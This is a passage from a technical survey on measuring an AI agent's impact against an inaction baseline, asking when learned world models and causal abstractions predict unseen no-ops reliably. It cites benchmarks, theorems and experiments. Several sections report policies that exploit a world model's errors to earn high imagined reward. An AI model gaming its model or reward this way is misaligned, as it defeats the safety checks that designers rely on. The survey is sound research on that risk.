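- The next state depends only on the current state and action, by rules that don't change with the agent's goal.
- Training finds the correct rule for each variable wherever the data cover the inputs to that rule.
- Each rule uses only a few inputs.
- In every new case, the data cover the inputs to each rule, even if the whole combination is new.

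If the rules differ between conditions, such as free movement and contact, the data must cover the inputs separately for each condition, and the network must detect which condition applies.

Let εₖ be the largest error of the learned rule for variable k on the inputs covered by the data. The error of the whole prediction is then at most

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²),

where K is the number of variables. If the largest errors are 0.03 for the robot and 0.04 for the dish, the prediction for the unseen combination is off by at most 0.05. Since these are worst-case errors, nobody can read them off an average test score.

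The second assumption is demanding. In the example, the dish's position always determines what the robot does, so the following rule fits every record as well as the true one:

p′ = p + 1 if b is at least 5, and p′ = p otherwise.

A network that learned this rule would predict that the robot moves to position 4 after a no-op at (3, 7). Nam and colleagues stress that they don't claim a network can identify the correct rules from an expert's records alone. A few no-ops with the dish at late positions would show that the rule is false.

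Long inaction rollouts cause trouble even with the true rules. If the dish starts at position 7, the data cover the inputs for the first two no-ops, but the third requires knowing what happens to a dish at position 9, which the data don't include.

Now suppose the robot can hold the dish in place, and always does so when the dish reaches position 8. The dish's rule now has two inputs, the dish's position and whether the robot is holding it. The data never contain a dish at position 8 that the robot isn't holding. That unseen combination is an input to a single rule, so the guarantee no longer applies.

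The leaning block is the same kind of case, because whether it falls depends on both its lean and the robot's action. With an added variable for support, the network could learn from blocks dropped elsewhere that unsupported blocks fall. But it would still have to learn that a leaning block has no support when nobody steadies it, and the robot's records contain no examples of this.

The proposition thus helps most with events that don't depend on the agent, such as a storm or a moving belt, and least with what the agent was preventing, where the agent's action and the object's state are part of the same rule. An inaction baseline needs both kinds of prediction. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, tasks with physical contact were harder than those with free movement.

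### Predicting when a language model will be right

If a network keeps using the same mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, variables found on familiar inputs should remain informative about its behavior. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They chose five tasks for which earlier research had proposed structural models and used distributed alignment search to find the key variables inside the network. They then changed the prompts for each task in two ways.

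| Task | Variable found in the network | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| IOI: name the person who receives an object | Whether the repeated name comes first or second | Chinese names; the sentence rewritten as a story and question |
| PriceTag: decide whether a price is within a range | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | A different currency symbol; typing errors |
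| RAVEL: name the country a city is in | The country | Another language; example cities all from one country |
| MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the answer | Options labeled with words such as "Alfa"; an extra option claiming that the answer is A |
| UnlearnHP: pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded request |

The changes did not alter the correct method for each task, but they lowered the network's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Huang and colleagues then tried to predict which outputs were correct.

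The main method, counterfactual simulation, is a series of interchange interventions. Suppose the network answers "Peru" to an unfamiliar prompt about a city. The experimenter copies the part of the internal state that holds the country into runs on several familiar prompts that the network had answered correctly. If those runs also produce "Peru", the network has probably computed the country in its usual way, and the method gives the original answer a high score. It needs no examples of wrong answers.

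Value probing takes less computation. The experimenter trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value from the same part of the internal state. The score for a new input is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A low score can mean that the internal state lies between the patterns for two values, or far from all the patterns seen in training.

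Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older approaches, confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probability that the network assigns to its own output. Correctness probes are classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones from the network's internal activations, without first finding out what those activations do.

They measured success by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct outputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct output scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

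On unfamiliar prompts, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines and came first under eight of the ten changes. The table shows one change for each task.

| Change | Best confidence score | Correctness probe on the last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
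| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, example cities from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Results on familiar prompts would not have revealed these differences. On the original PriceTag prompts, the correctness probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 versus 0.907), but its score fell much further when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation had a smaller advantage on MMLU and UnlearnHP, where researchers know less about how the network does the task. Value probing was often no better than the older methods.

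A follow-up on RAVEL varied the country that supplied the example cities. The network's accuracy was 89% with Vietnamese examples and 72% with Surinamese ones. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739 between those two cases, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

Huang and colleagues compared interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with AUC-ROC on familiar prompts. Locations in the network with a higher IIA generally better predicted whether its answer would be correct, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but were poor predictors on unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues think the network computes the variables at those locations easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

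These experiments are evidence that causal variables can stay informative beyond the data used to find them. But the experiments use those variables to predict whether an output is correct, not whether the structural model is faithful. If the network retrieves the wrong country and then uses it as the structural model describes, the output is wrong even though the model describes the network correctly. The reverse happened in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, where a language model answered questions about a list correctly but the positional account of its method mostly failed.

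A designer could adapt counterfactual simulation to inaction by using a scene with a leaning block and a no-op as the source and recorded scenes as the bases. Success would show that the copied variable has its expected effect in the recorded scenes. The rest of each run would still come from a recorded scene, so the test could miss anything else the network does differently when nobody steadies the block. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that should leave the correct way to solve the task the same, such as a new currency symbol, whereas replacing the robot's steadying hand with a no-op changes one of the causes of the outcome.

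## The view that impact should be measured only where the model can be trusted

A designer can try to avoid relying on a structural model in unfamiliar cases, without settling whether it is right about them. On this view, designers choose which counterfactual questions to use in an impact measure, and should prefer a modest question that can be answered with the model over an ambitious one that can't. Apart from the work on baselines, the research behind this view comes from statistics, reinforcement learning and the general theory of causal abstraction, so applying it to impact measures is an inference.

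### Keeping the comparison short

The simplest way to rely on fewer of the model's predictions is to use the stepwise inaction baseline, which needs only one, whereas a baseline of inaction since the start may need hundreds.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan with a flawed world model. Let δ be the model's error for the worst pair of state and action, measured as the largest gap between the true and the predicted probability of any set of next states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a discount factor γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The mistake to avoid is a reversal, in which the model ranks one policy above another by more than ε in total reward, although it is really worse by more than ε. No reversal can happen if the effective horizon is at most

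H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far takes a model 100 times as accurate.

This supports short comparisons only by analogy. The theorem assumes that the reward function is the same in the model and in reality, but a penalty computed from the model changes with the model. The horizon also depends on the worst-case error δ. If the model assigns probability 1 to a leaning block staying up after a no-op, and the block is certain to fall, δ is 1 and the horizon shrinks to two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. A short comparison stops errors from accumulating, but it can't correct an error in the first step.

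It also misses delayed effects unless the designer adds an inaction rollout, which brings back much of the distance that the stepwise baseline was supposed to remove. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. A fall from 80 meters takes about four seconds, so an agent that acts ten times a second would need a rollout of 40 no-ops to detect the damage.

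The designer could cap the rollout at a length over which the model's predictions are reliable. But an agent that plans further ahead than the cap could then prefer actions whose damage occurs too late to be measured. Better training may raise the cap. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two world models of a four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. The predictions of a model trained on eight-step rollouts eventually collapsed, while those of a model trained with adaptively shortened rollouts stayed coherent for 160 steps. Those predictions were of the robot's own joint angles, a narrower target than everything the robot might affect.

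### Checking the question before answering it

A world model returns a prediction for any state and action, so a designer needs some other way to identify the cases where the prediction cannot be trusted. Political scientists have the same difficulty with regression models. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) point out that if a linear model predicts $1,000 more in annual income from one more year of education, it also predicts $50,000 more from 50 more years, and nothing in the calculation marks the second prediction as absurd.

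King and Zeng compare two models, g₁ and g₂, that fit the data about equally well and agree at a point x* in the middle of it. If their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, then at any other point x

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − x*|.

The two models can disagree more as distance from the data grows, and the data can't show which one is right. For the robot, g₁ and g₂ could be two structural models with the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on recorded scenes. The formula gives only the largest possible gap between them, so they might still agree far from those scenes.

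King and Zeng use the convex hull of the data to decide when a question is too far away. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains every data point. With two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Answering a question requires interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

Suppose each record gives a block's lean in degrees and the force in newtons with which the robot steadies it, and the outermost records are (0, 0), (0, 1), (20, 3) and (20, 5). The point (10, 2.5) is inside the hull because it is halfway between (0, 0) and (20, 5). Doing nothing about a block that leans by 15 degrees is the point (15, 0). A check on one variable at a time would accept this point, because 15 degrees and zero newtons are each within the recorded range. But the point is outside the hull, because the hull's lower edge runs from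 (0, 0) to (20, 3) and is at 2.25 newtons when the lean is 15 degrees.

With many variables, listing the faces of the hull takes too long. King and Zeng avoid this by checking membership directly with a standard method called linear programming. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They applied the check to a dataset on the collapse of states, asking what would have happened if every full democracy had been an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 cases (each a country in a given year) fell inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside, because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects.

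The test can also be too lenient. King and Zeng note that a point may lie inside the hull but far from any data, and this can easily happen with a no-op. Suppose the robot's action is a velocity between −1 and 1, and the robot has always moved at full speed to the left or to the right. The no-op, a velocity of 0, lies between the two, so it passes the test although the robot has never stood still. King and Zeng therefore also measure the distance from a counterfactual to each data point. They divide the difference in each variable by that variable's range, then average the results.

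The test becomes far too strict when the data have many dimensions. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

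Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 dimensions of a trained image classifier's internal states. For ImageNet photographs, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. A designer who applied this test to a world model's internal state would probably reject almost every question, including ordinary ones that the network answers well. Distance from the hull may be more useful. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), test images fall outside the training hull but much closer to it than random data do.

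The hull test is more practical for a structural model because the model has few variables. But a scene may look ordinary in those variables and differ in one the model leaves out, such as whether anyone is holding the block.

King and Zeng (2009) accept, in a reply to critics titled *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, that their measures may be too conservative for a researcher whose modeling assumptions are correct. Someone who knows how blocks fall, for example, doesn't need a record of every fall. The measures are for people who are not sure that their model has the right equations, and a designer with a good IIA on recorded scenes still can't be sure of that.

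### Limiting how far the policy moves

Even if the current counterfactual questions are close to the data, a new policy can take the agent to states where such questions are no longer close to it. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) limits how much a policy may change at each update. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, which aims to replace a policy with one that is not substantially worse.

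They illustrate the danger with an agent that can reach one region where it earns 1 at every step, or take a different action that leads to a region where all rewards are negative. The behaviour policy almost never takes that action, so mistakes about the second region hardly affect the world model's training error. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there. A policy optimized inside the model therefore goes to that region and does worse than the behaviour policy.

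Delgrange and colleagues therefore confine the new policy π′ to a neighborhood of the old policy π. For every state s and every action a that the old policy might take,

2 − C ≤ π′(a | s) / π(a | s) ≤ C,

where C is between 1 and 2. The two policies must also have equal support, meaning that exactly the same actions are possible in each state. If C is 1.05, an action that had a probability of 0.20 may now have a probability between 0.19 and 0.21.

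Their second theorem limits the difference between the total reward the new policy would earn in the real environment and in the world model. If γ is above ½, C is below 1/γ and the model's predictions don't vary too sharply between similar states, the difference is at most

E · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) / (1/D − γ).

E is the average length of an episode under the old policy. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors about rewards and next states on the old policy's data, K depends on how sharply the model's predictions vary, and D is the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. With γ = 0.9, raising D from 1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the limit, and raising it to 1.10 multiplies the limit by 11. The theorem turns an average error on the old policy's data into a guarantee about a new policy, but only if the new policy differs very little from the old one.

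A policy of permanent inaction is outside the neighborhood unless the agent already never acts. It gives the no-op a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. If the old policy ever took another action, the ratio for that action is 0, which is below 2 − C, and the two policies no longer have equal support. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a baseline of inaction since the start. Because the condition has to hold in every state, the guarantee also doesn't cover a policy that always takes the no-op in just one state, if the old policy sometimes did something else there.

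The designer could try to approach inaction in small steps and collect new data after each one. With γ = 0.99, C must be below about 1.0101. At C = 1.01, a robot that starts out idle 5% of the time would need more than 600 updates to become idle 99% of the time. By then the robot would have let many blocks fall, and the designer would have enough records of inaction to have little need for the guarantee.

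Another limitation of the theorem as part of an impact measure is that calculating L_R requires the true reward for each recorded step, and nobody observes the true value of a penalty that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The neighborhood can make it harder for the agent to seek out states where the baseline is wrong, but it does not correct the baseline in the states the agent already visits.

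Delgrange and colleagues tested a practical version, DeepSPI, on 57 Atari games with added randomness. DeepSPI removes the incentive for large policy changes but does not strictly forbid them. It matched or beat PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and its world model predicted next states more accurately than a rival method's did. A variant that improved its policy using only imagined trajectories made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the comparison methods.

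### Requiring the abstraction to hold under changed conditions

A designer could require the abstraction to hold under a wider range of conditions instead of restricting the agent. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) studies pairs of structural models, one detailed and one simple, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. Earlier methods fit the map between the two models for a single distribution of disturbances. Felekis and colleagues look for a map that works across a range of distributions, which they call the ambiguity set.

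The set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the observed one. The distance between two distributions is the root mean square of how far the samples would have to move to turn one into the other. Moving every sample by 1 unit gives a distance of 1, and so does moving a quarter of them by 2 units, since √(¼ × 2²) = 1. The fitting procedure, DiRoCA, alternates between shifting the samples within the radius to make the two models disagree as much as possible and adjusting the map to reduce the disagreement.

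For a map T, which has to be linear, the squared disagreement under any allowed shift is at most the average over interventions of

(r_h + z + r_ℓ · ‖T‖)².

Here z is the disagreement without a shift, ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector, and r_h and r_ℓ are the radii for the simple and detailed models, each multiplied by the square root of the number of samples. If z is 2 and the other three quantities are 1, the limit is 16, while the squared disagreement without a shift is 4.

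Another theorem helps to choose the radius by giving a value at which the set very probably contains the true distribution behind the data. This value shrinks as the number of samples grows, but with six variables, halving it takes about 64 times as much data. The resulting radius accounts for sampling error but not for what happens when an agent stops acting.

The table shows the average abstraction error in three of the experiments, where lower is better. In the first two, Felekis and colleagues added noise to all the test data. In the third, they deliberately mismatched some interventions between the detailed model and the simple one.

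| Method | Battery manufacturing, with noise | Colored digits, with noise | Simulated lung-cancer diagnosis, mismatched interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach with a radius of zero | 320.2 | 22,200.7 | 305.5 |
| DiRoCA, radius from the theorem | 297.2 | 215.0 | 459.1 |
| DiRoCA, best radius tried | 268.4 | 48.2 | 304.1 |

The gain on the digits is very large, although another non-robust method had an error of only 470.7 there. The battery results varied so much between runs (with standard deviations of around 150) that the differences mean little. In the third column, the radius from the theorem made the results worse. The best radius did well throughout, but Felekis and colleagues picked it by looking at performance in each setting, which a designer with no data on inaction couldn't do. In the linear simulations, the version with a radius of zero was slightly better than the robust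 versions when the test data contained little or no noise.

One could describe the robot's inaction as a shift in the disturbance to its action. Suppose the robot steadies a block with 3 newtons in a quarter of its scenes and applies no force in the rest. Removing that force everywhere is a shift of √(¼ × 3²) = 1.5. If the radius is 1, inaction lies outside the ambiguity set, so the limit on the disagreement doesn't apply. The abstraction might still hold for inaction, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect it. A radius of 1.5 would include inaction, but the limit would be looser and the abstraction might fit ordinary scenes less well.

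A more natural approach would be to treat the no-op as an intervention and include it when fitting the map, which the method allows. With the world model's own response to the no-op as the target, the designer could secure fidelity for inaction, though not accuracy. The method also assumes that the causal graphs of both models and the correspondence between their interventions are already known. For a neural network, these are much of what an interpretability researcher is trying to find out.

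### Counting uncertainty as impact

If some questions about inaction have no reliable answer, the agent could pay for the uncertainty. The idea has a precedent in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods from 2020. MOPO replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

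where u is the model's uncertainty about the action and λ sets its weight. MOPO-style methods usually estimate u by training several networks on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. MOReL builds a pessimistic version of the environment that discourages the agent from leaving known regions. The penalty in MOPO has the same form as an impact penalty, with uncertainty in place of deviation. A more recent method, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), adds uncertainty to a safety cost, which is closer still to what an impact measure would need.

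One version for impact measures would use several models of inaction and penalize the agent for the largest impact that any of them implies. In the example of the building with ten rooms, the baseline wrongly included a flood in room 2, so the robot chose a repair that flooded four rooms (option A) over a better one that would have flooded one (option B). If a second model gets room 2 right, the largest impacts are four rooms for A and two for B. Both options then score 2, so pessimism stops the robot from preferring A but doesn't make it prefer B.

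More uncertainty can stop the robot from acting at all. Suppose the models make the same prediction about room 2 but differ on rooms 5 to 8, which some of them predict will flood if the robot does nothing. Both repairs would keep those rooms dry. The largest impact is now eight rooms for A and five for B, so their scores are −6 and −4. Inaction scores 0 because it is the baseline. Uncertainty about whether inaction is safe therefore leads the robot to do nothing, and four rooms flood if the models that predict flooding are right.

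The effect of an uncertainty penalty depends on which prediction is uncertain. MOPO penalizes uncertainty about the outcome of the action the agent takes. If a robot has rarely stood idle, the outcome of the no-op would be less certain than that of its usual repair, so the penalty would push the robot towards actions it has often taken, including harmful ones. A designer who also adds an impact penalty might find that it favors the no-op while the uncertainty penalty discourages it.

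The weight λ also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports tests with the ANYmal-D robot, using data from an expert policy. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in imagination by exploiting the model's errors but made little progress when evaluated, while a weight of 1.0 worked well. In a reproduction of this setup, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* found that a stronger penalty kept the policy in better-known states but also lowered its imagined reward. Researchers could find a good λ for walking because they could evaluate how the robot walked. A comparable check for an impact penalty would require knowing the true consequences of inaction.

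All of this assumes that the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. If every network learned from records in which the robot steadied each leaning block, they may all predict that the block stays up after a no-op, and their agreement would make the uncertainty estimate low. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) argues more generally that existing estimates stay confident about exactly what the model has never experienced. The estimates can also be too high. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the variance across an ensemble can reflect real randomness in the environment as well as ignorance. An impact measure that used this variance could penalize the robot for unpredictable weather.

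*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealized agent that avoids some of these problems. The agent assigns a probability to every world model in a large class and updates the probabilities as it learns. An agent that is "95% pessimistic" takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds 95%, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. If four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, it considers the first three.

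Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a suitable class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent very probably never causes an event of a given kind for the first time. The guarantee compares the future with the past, so the designer needs no inaction baseline and doesn't have to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. For example, if no block has ever fallen, the agent has a reason to keep steadying the blocks.

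They also deal with the objection that a pessimist may never try anything. Their agent can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, the agent performs at least about as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high impact penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. In the building example, the robot would report that it can't tell whether rooms 5 to 8 are in danger, and a person could check.

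The guarantee holds only if the true environment is in the agent's class of models, and the calculation is intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett, who found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The theorem also protects only against first occurrences, so it does not cover a robot flooding a second building after it has already flooded one.

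## Whether learned world models are right about actions seldom taken

The three views differ on whether a structural model that matches a network on familiar inputs will also match it on unfamiliar ones. Even if it does, it will repeat the network's mistakes about inaction, so someone who trusts the structural model also needs a reason to trust the network's predictions about actions the agent has seldom taken.

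### How a network can learn to ignore the action

Nothing in ordinary training forces a world model to use the action it receives, as the flooding example showed. Nam and colleagues describe the problem with two equations. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy chooses that action. Someone who watches the agent without noting its actions sees s′ follow s with probability

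T^π(s′ | s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all actions (for continuous actions it becomes an integral). The network is supposed to learn T. It may instead learn

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s),

which has the action on the left-hand side but not on the right.

Suppose the robot steadies 99 out of 100 leaning blocks and does nothing about the other one. A steadied block never falls, and an unsteadied one always does. The sum is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A network that predicts a 1% chance of a fall whatever the robot does is almost completely wrong about the no-op, but its mean squared error on the records is only about 0.01. If the robot steadies every block, the error disappears altogether. The network can then learn

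T̂(s, a) = f(s, π(s)),

where f is the environment's true rule and π(s) is the one action the policy takes in state s. This network has zero training error, and so does a network that has learned f itself. The records give no reason to prefer either.

We can distinguish a model that accounts for the action from one that ignores it only by testing actions the policy would not have chosen. If steadying and doing nothing have different results, a model that predicts the same result for both must be wrong about at least one.

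### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam and colleagues built a benchmark called AnyGoal to run tests of this kind. They took networks trained on expert demonstrations of four simulated tasks and tested them on eight variants, with 400 episodes each. The variants keep the physics of the original task but change the goal, so the agent has to combine familiar states and actions in ways the expert rarely did.

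In TwoRoom, the agent moves through a narrow opening to a target in another room. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot, and in Cube, a robot picks up a cube and places it elsewhere.

Nam and colleagues checked that no single factor in a variant, such as the angle of the block or a motor command, was new. They compared each factor with the original data in up to three ways. At least 99% of its values had to lie within the original range. At least 95% had to be no further from the center of the original data than 99% of that data was. And at least 95% had to lie where the original data were denser than they were around their sparsest 1% of points. Every factor passed. They then applied the density test to the action and the whole state together, this time looking for a low score, which meant that the combination was rare.

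A network that works from images can fail because it misreads the scene. To rule this out, Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors that received the true positions and angles directly. The table gives the results for one of them, a transformer. Planning success is the share of episodes in which a planner using the predictor reached its goal. The last column is the squared error of predictions five environment steps ahead on the variant, divided by the same error on the original task.

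| Variant | What the agent has to do | Planning success, original task | Planning success, variant | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | Follow a triangular route | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Avoid-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | 93% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Avoid-Peg | Move the arm around the box without touching the peg | 74% | 92% | 1.5 |
| Cube-Hop | Move between points without the cube | 30% | 95% | 14 |
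| Stack-T | Lay the block across the marked T to form a plus | 93% | 71% | 476 |
| Push-T Antigoal | Push the block away from its usual goal | 93% | 81% | 52 |
| Extract-Peg | Take the peg out of the box | 74% | 17% | 54 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Hold the cube by opposite edges | 30% | 19% | 940 |

Planning success stayed the same or rose in the first four variants, which involve free movement, and fell in the other four, which require contact with an object. The two other predictors showed the same pattern in planning. In the contact variants, prediction error often rose by one to three orders of magnitude. This fits the proposition that new combinations do little harm if each separate rule gets familiar inputs.

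The largest ratios need careful interpretation because they start from very small errors. The transformer's squared error on the original Cube task was 0.000056, so a 940-fold increase brings it to about 0.05. Another of the three predictors already had an error of 0.05 on the original task. Its error on Cube-Diagonal was lower than that, which reflects how poorly it had learned the original task more than how well it generalized.

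Cube-Hop is a more worrying case for an impact measure than its 95% success rate suggests. The transformer's error rose 14-fold at five steps, and another predictor's rose 30-fold at five steps and 181-fold at 25. Planning could still succeed because many routes lead to the goal and the planner needs only one. But an impact measure must predict what follows from one particular sequence of actions, the no-ops, so the prediction error is the relevant result. The contact results are also the closer comparison for the leaning block, since the measure must predict what happens when the robot's hand is no longer there.

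Predictors that worked from images had further trouble. LeWorldModel, which learns its own compressed version of each image, fell from 85% planning success on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, where the agent only had to move around the block. The Sensorimotor World Model has a similar design but is also trained so that the action can be recovered from two successive internal states. It succeeded in 85% of episodes on both tasks, but in only 32% on Stack-T and 51% on Push-T Antigoal, the contact variants. Training a network to keep track of actions may therefore protect it from the simplest form of the problem without teaching it what happens when objects touch.

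### Measuring whether the action matters to the network

Nam and colleagues also looked for the cause directly. They held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action a with each of nine alternatives a′, and measured how far LeWorldModel's internal representation φ moved on average:

S(s) = (1/9) · Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

A network that ignores the action has S(s) = 0. In all four original tasks, S was lower in regions where the expert's goal largely dictated its behavior. In Push-T, for example, the expert almost always heads towards the block when the agent is far from it, and the network responded less to other actions in those states.

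Low sensitivity doesn't prove an error, as the paper acknowledges. A robot pressed against a wall stays put under several different actions, and an accurate network should predict that. But we would also expect this pattern if the network had partly learned to predict from the expert's habits instead of from the action's effect.

The nine alternatives included the no-op, but Nam and colleagues report only the average over all nine. If a designer kept only the no-op term, S would be the distance between the network's predictions for the agent's action and for inaction. That is a one-step impact estimate in the network's own coordinates. It will be too low wherever the network's predictions reflect the agent's habits instead of the action's effect.

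### Coverage in a larger model

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, with a record of every action, and trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from what the environment really does, and they distinguish three kinds:

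- In a perceptual hallucination, the network misrepresents the scene before predicting anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent in the right place but surround it with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In an action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, a long prediction comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

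Hansen and Wang detect the second kind by shuffling actions among a batch of recorded examples, so that each example gets an action from another. They then divide the network's prediction error with the wrong actions by its error with the right ones. A ratio near 1 means the action makes no difference to the error, and they count a model with a ratio of up to 1.1 as ignoring the action. On ten tasks absent from training, their first model averaged 1.12.

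The shuffle test would be easy to run on a robot's world model, but its result is an average over the batch, so a network that used the action almost everywhere and ignored it only for leaning blocks would probably pass. The test also shows only that wrong actions make the predictions worse, and a network can pass it while still predicting the no-op's outcome incorrectly.

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that don't require knowing the true outcome. The first measures how much the predicted internal state changes when it is converted into an image and back. The network produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the second signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps. The third measures how much the prediction varies when it is repeated from different random noise. All three rise when a lot is happening in the scene, so Hansen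 and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion.

On 9,000 recorded sequences kept out of training, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality. The signals had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 to 0.89 for identifying ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for divergence (guessing gives 0.5). Motion alone scored 0.80 and 0.93 respectively, so the signals add useful information about ignored actions but almost none about divergence.

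These figures are encouraging for a designer who wants to know when to distrust a baseline. But Hansen and Wang aggregated the AUC-ROC scores by task, and it is easier to find the tasks in which a network tends to ignore actions than the particular states in which it does. The third signal can also be low where the prediction is wrong, just as several networks can make the same mistake.

### Repairing the gaps

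Hansen and Wang attribute all three kinds of hallucination to gaps in the data and tried two remedies. The first was to keep the existing data but sample every task equally often during further training. Twenty of the tasks had supplied 26% of all frames, while the twenty smallest had supplied 0.7%. Equal sampling raised the shuffle ratio by 0.29 on average and improved long predictions. A designer could similarly oversample rare no-ops if the records contain some.

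The second remedy was to collect new data. Hansen and Wang gathered 50 new trajectories for each of the ten unfamiliar tasks and for each of ten familiar ones, then trained the model further. They repeated this with several ways of choosing actions, including a "curiosity" method that picked actions for which the first warning signal was high. The table shows the results on the unfamiliar tasks. Prediction quality is in decibels relative to repeating the last image, so a negative number means the model did worse than repeating the image would. The task score runs from 0 to 1.

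| Source of the new data | Shuffle ratio | Prediction quality | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No-ops only | 1.55 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.04 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 2.34 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Fifty trajectories were enough to turn useless predictions into fairly good ones. The no-op data helped least, and the planner did worse with it than with no new data at all. This is a poor guide to its value for an impact measure, though, because the test trajectories came from experts and from people at play. Hansen and Wang observe that the source most similar to the test set tended to do best. A test on inaction might therefore have favored the no-op data, but they didn't run one. On the ten familiar tasks, the no-op data raised the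 task score from 0.256 to 0.316, so it isn't harmful in general. (Each task score is an average over only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.)

Neither study tested an inaction baseline as such. Together they suggest that designers should collect no-ops on purpose, and that it matters where they collect them. Recording episodes in which the robot stands idle throughout would show only what happens to untouched blocks, not what happens when the robot stops halfway through building a tower. A stepwise inaction baseline needs records in which the robot does its job and then stops. Hansen and Wang collected something close to this in their original training data, switching between behaviors within an episode and sometimes replacing an expert's actions with zeros for several steps.

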